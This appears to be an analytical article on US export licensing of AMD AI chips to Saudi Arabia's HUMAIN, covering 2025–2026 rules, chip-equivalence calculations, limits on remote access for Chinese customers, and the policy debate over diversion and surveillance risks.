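Al Majalla's *Buying a brain* puts Saudi Arabia's limit lower, at nearly 18,000 GB300s. Nvidia and HUMAIN had announced a first order of 18,000 in May 2025, so the magazine may have confused the order with the limit. The figure is also about half of 35,000, which would fit a single limit shared by the two companies, but Bloomberg's reading is more natural.

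The approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department said that BIS was discussing these with the companies and would monitor compliance. The department did not specify the requirements in its statement, but for a data centre of this kind they could include guarded access, a register of chips, customer checks and regular reports to BIS.

The American and Saudi governments agreed to an AI partnership in the same week, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. The Commerce Department mentions the partnership as background to the approvals. The partnership gives the trade political support, but AMD still needs a licence to ship the chips.

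### What changed in 2026

On 15 January BIS relaxed its policy on selling certain chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made approval possible under conditions that include third-party testing and customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. The policy covers only chips with a TPP below 21,000, which excludes the far more powerful MI355X, but the conditions suggest what BIS may require of HUMAIN.

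On 31 May, BIS reminded exporters in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they need a licence to supply these items to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is located. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023. AMD would therefore need a licence to sell the chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Riyadh.

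In July the United States gave the United Arab Emirates much better terms than Saudi Arabia. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Emirati government and approved companies no longer need licences for advanced chips. The approved companies include G42 and American companies operating in the country, such as Amazon and xAI. HUMAIN and G42 had received the same authorisation eight months earlier, but the July rule does not benefit HUMAIN.

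The UAE decision drew criticism in Congress, where Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks. BIS also promised to favourably review applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor. MGX had used a digital currency linked to President Trump's family for a $2 billion investment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). A similar exemption for HUMAIN, which the Saudi crown prince chairs, could meet the same kind of opposition.

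The biggest change came in November, when BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This rule formally removed the diffusion rule and restored the older licence requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. AMD therefore clearly needs a licence for Saudi Arabia. The rule also extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and created the new limits on renting out chips.

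### Which licence covers the running cluster

AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN do not name a licence in their August release, and the Commerce Department does not mention AMD in its statement of November 2025. The authorisation in that statement may still cover the MI355X cluster, because the word "equivalent" could include other manufacturers' chips. Alternatively, AMD may have obtained a separate licence. The cluster was live nine months after the authorisation, which fits either explanation.

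Whether 13,000 MI355X chips would fit within the limit depends on what counts as one "GB300". Nvidia uses the name for a module with one CPU and two GPUs, but people also use it for a single GPU from that module. Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) values 35,000 GB300s at roughly $1 billion, or about $29,000 each, which is plausible for one GPU but too low for a module with two.

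The department didn't say how to compare different chips either. TPP is the obvious measure because BIS already uses it. Each GPU in a GB300 has a peak of 15 petaflops in four-bit arithmetic, which gives a TPP of 60,000, almost the same as the MI355X's. The two chips differ much more when compared in the same number format.

| Meaning of one GB300 | Basis of comparison | 13,000 MI355X chips equal | Share of 35,000 |
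|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | TPP | 13,100 | 37% |
| One GPU | Four-bit speed | 8,700 | 25% |
| One GPU | Six-bit speed | 26,200 | 75% |
| Module with two GPUs | TPP | 6,500 | 19% |

The cluster fits in every row. By TPP it would fit even if HUMAIN had to share the 35,000 equally with G42.

HUMAIN's purchases from Nvidia leave less room under the limit. Its October 2026 expansion alone involves 27,000 Nvidia GPUs, some of which will be the faster Vera Rubin models. Adding 13,100 for the AMD chips brings the total to about 40,000. Unless the unit is the two-GPU module, HUMAIN must therefore have, or soon need, permission beyond the 2025 authorisation. A separate licence for AMD's chips would also ease the problem.

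### Whether the 2027 phase needs new licences

The MI455X has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 161,000, 2.7 times that of a GB300 GPU. If the partners use the full 250 MW, the 2027 phase could hold 49,000 to 65,000 of these chips, equivalent to roughly 130,000 to 175,000 GB300 GPUs. This is about four to five times the number authorised. If the authorisation counts two-GPU modules instead of single GPUs, the total is still about twice the limit or more.

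HUMAIN's authorisation for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 GPUs would cover only about 13,000 MI455X chips, even if HUMAIN had used none of it. Those chips would fill 181 Helios racks and need a site of 50 to 67 MW. AMD could start the expansion under the existing limit but would need further approval to finish it.

Who buys the chips may matter as much as how many are sold. A licence normally names the companies involved in a sale, and the 2025 approval went to HUMAIN. If the joint venture buys the chips, AMD may need a licence that names the venture. Having American shareholders is unlikely to exempt the venture, because HUMAIN is to hold the majority. The November 2026 rule's exclusion for companies with American headquarters also applies only to the five newly added countries.

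About six months passed between AMD's first agreement with HUMAIN and the 2025 authorisation. If the next approval took as long, AMD would have to apply by early 2027 to ship chips in the middle of that year. AMD may already have applied without announcing it, since companies rarely publish their licence applications.

### Renting chips to customers "in the Kingdom and beyond"

Before November 2026, BIS's chip controls did not prevent a Chinese company that could not buy an MI355X from renting one in Saudi Arabia. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The 2026 rule narrows that exemption. BIS (2026) justified it as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

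An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. For the Saudi cluster, the limit works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 60,400 ≈ 199 MI355X chips

That is about 25 servers, or 1.5% of a 13,000-chip cluster. One Helios rack has 11.6 million TPP, so under this rule HUMAIN could rent one rack, but not two, to Chinese customers without a licence.

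Under the rule's text, the restriction applies to data centres "wherever located", which includes Saudi Arabia, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as applying to data centres in embargoed countries. The location of a customer's office matters little, so HUMAIN can serve a French company's office in Shanghai without counting it towards the limit, but must count a Chinese carmaker's office in Riyadh.

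Several details affect HUMAIN's business:

- The limit covers indirect access. If HUMAIN rents chips to another cloud company, such as Together AI or Nebius, it also has to ask who that company's customers are.
- Computing power in "linked" data centres counts together. HUMAIN cannot stay below the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work among connected sites in Riyadh and Dammam.
- HUMAIN itself can need a licence. If a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must apply.
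- Group D:5 includes Libya and Sudan as well as China. Amin wants to serve customers across the region, and some of them may be in these countries.

It is less clear whether small customers are counted together. Wiley describes the limit as applying to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If ten Chinese start-ups each rented 50 chips, HUMAIN would exceed the limit under Morrison Foerster's reading but not under Wiley's.

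Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show users, are exempt. BIS reviews other applications case by case, so it could grant a licence to serve a Chinese customer.

Data centres that already provided more than 12 million TPP to such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". HUMAIN has not said whether it has Chinese customers on the cluster. If it does and keeps serving them without a licence, it could put the chips for the 2027 phase at risk.

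The rule may still change, as BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the treatment of linked sites to be key issues. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule for BIS. Good relations with the licensing agency may therefore not be enough for HUMAIN.

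### The dispute over selling chips to Saudi Arabia

The Commerce Department defends the exports as a way to maintain American leadership in AI. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes them as part of a broader policy of "Compute Diplomacy" and as a precedent for regulating such deals. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, argued in 2025 that overly strict controls would drive friendly countries to Chinese suppliers, above all Huawei. Once Saudi engineers have written their software for AMD or Nvidia chips, switching to Huawei's would take time and money.

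Huawei could not have replaced these chips in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to customers in China. If each had a TPP of about 12,500, roughly that of Huawei's Ascend 910C, the year's output would have a quarter to a third of the computing power planned for the 2027 phase of the Saudi project. Huawei's production can grow, so the argument for keeping customers on American technology is stronger over ten years than over two.

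Critics' most common fear is that the chips will end up in China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, complained in May 2025 that nobody had explained how Saudi Arabia and the UAE would prevent this. American officials suspect that chips sold elsewhere have already reached China. Johnson describes reports that the Asian company Megaspeed was involved in deals for $12 billion of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

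Sacks replied that AI servers stand in racks that weigh about two tons, so an inspector can count them. This is a good answer for a cluster like HUMAIN's, which may fill only one or two buildings. Inspectors would still have to open some servers and check serial numbers, because an empty case looks much like a full one, and they would need to return regularly.

Location verification could fill the gaps between visits. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, proposed in May 2025, would require it for exported AI chips. In one method, a trusted computer in Riyadh sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 500 km. A round trip to a chip in Shanghai, about 7,200 km from Riyadh, would take at least 72 milliseconds over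 fibre.

Counting the chips and checking their location would not reveal a Chinese company renting them from abroad, so BIS relies on HUMAIN to investigate its customers and their owners. A Chinese laboratory could rent the chips through a shell company in a third country. HUMAIN earns money from every customer it accepts, but it has a strong reason to be careful, because the penalty of losing access to American chips would cost it far more than losing one customer.

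Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has a broader objection to large training clusters in the Middle East. In a message to employees that Wired published in July 2025, he argued that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. He was writing to explain why Anthropic would nevertheless seek investment from the Gulf. Customer checks do not address this objection, because the government itself owns the data centre.

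Washington would keep some influence over such an owner, because Saudi Arabia would need American licences for each new generation of chips and depends on AMD for repairs and software updates. But the chips already installed would keep working for years. HUMAIN's current cluster is small by the standards of the leading AI companies, so Amodei's concern applies much more to the planned gigawatt of capacity than to this cluster.

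AI could also make repression easier, because a government that punishes people for online posts could use language models to search for those posts. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that a Saudi court had sentenced a retired teacher, Mohammed al-Ghamdi, to death over his posts and activity on X and YouTube. An appeals court later overturned the sentence, and he received 30 years in prison instead.

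Limits on the number of chips would hardly prevent surveillance of online posts. At the roughly 100,000 tokens per second that AMD reached in MLPerf, one eight-chip server could process more than 170 million 50-token posts a day. Only a restriction on how HUMAIN and its customers use the chips could address such surveillance, and the Commerce Department has not said whether its security conditions include one.
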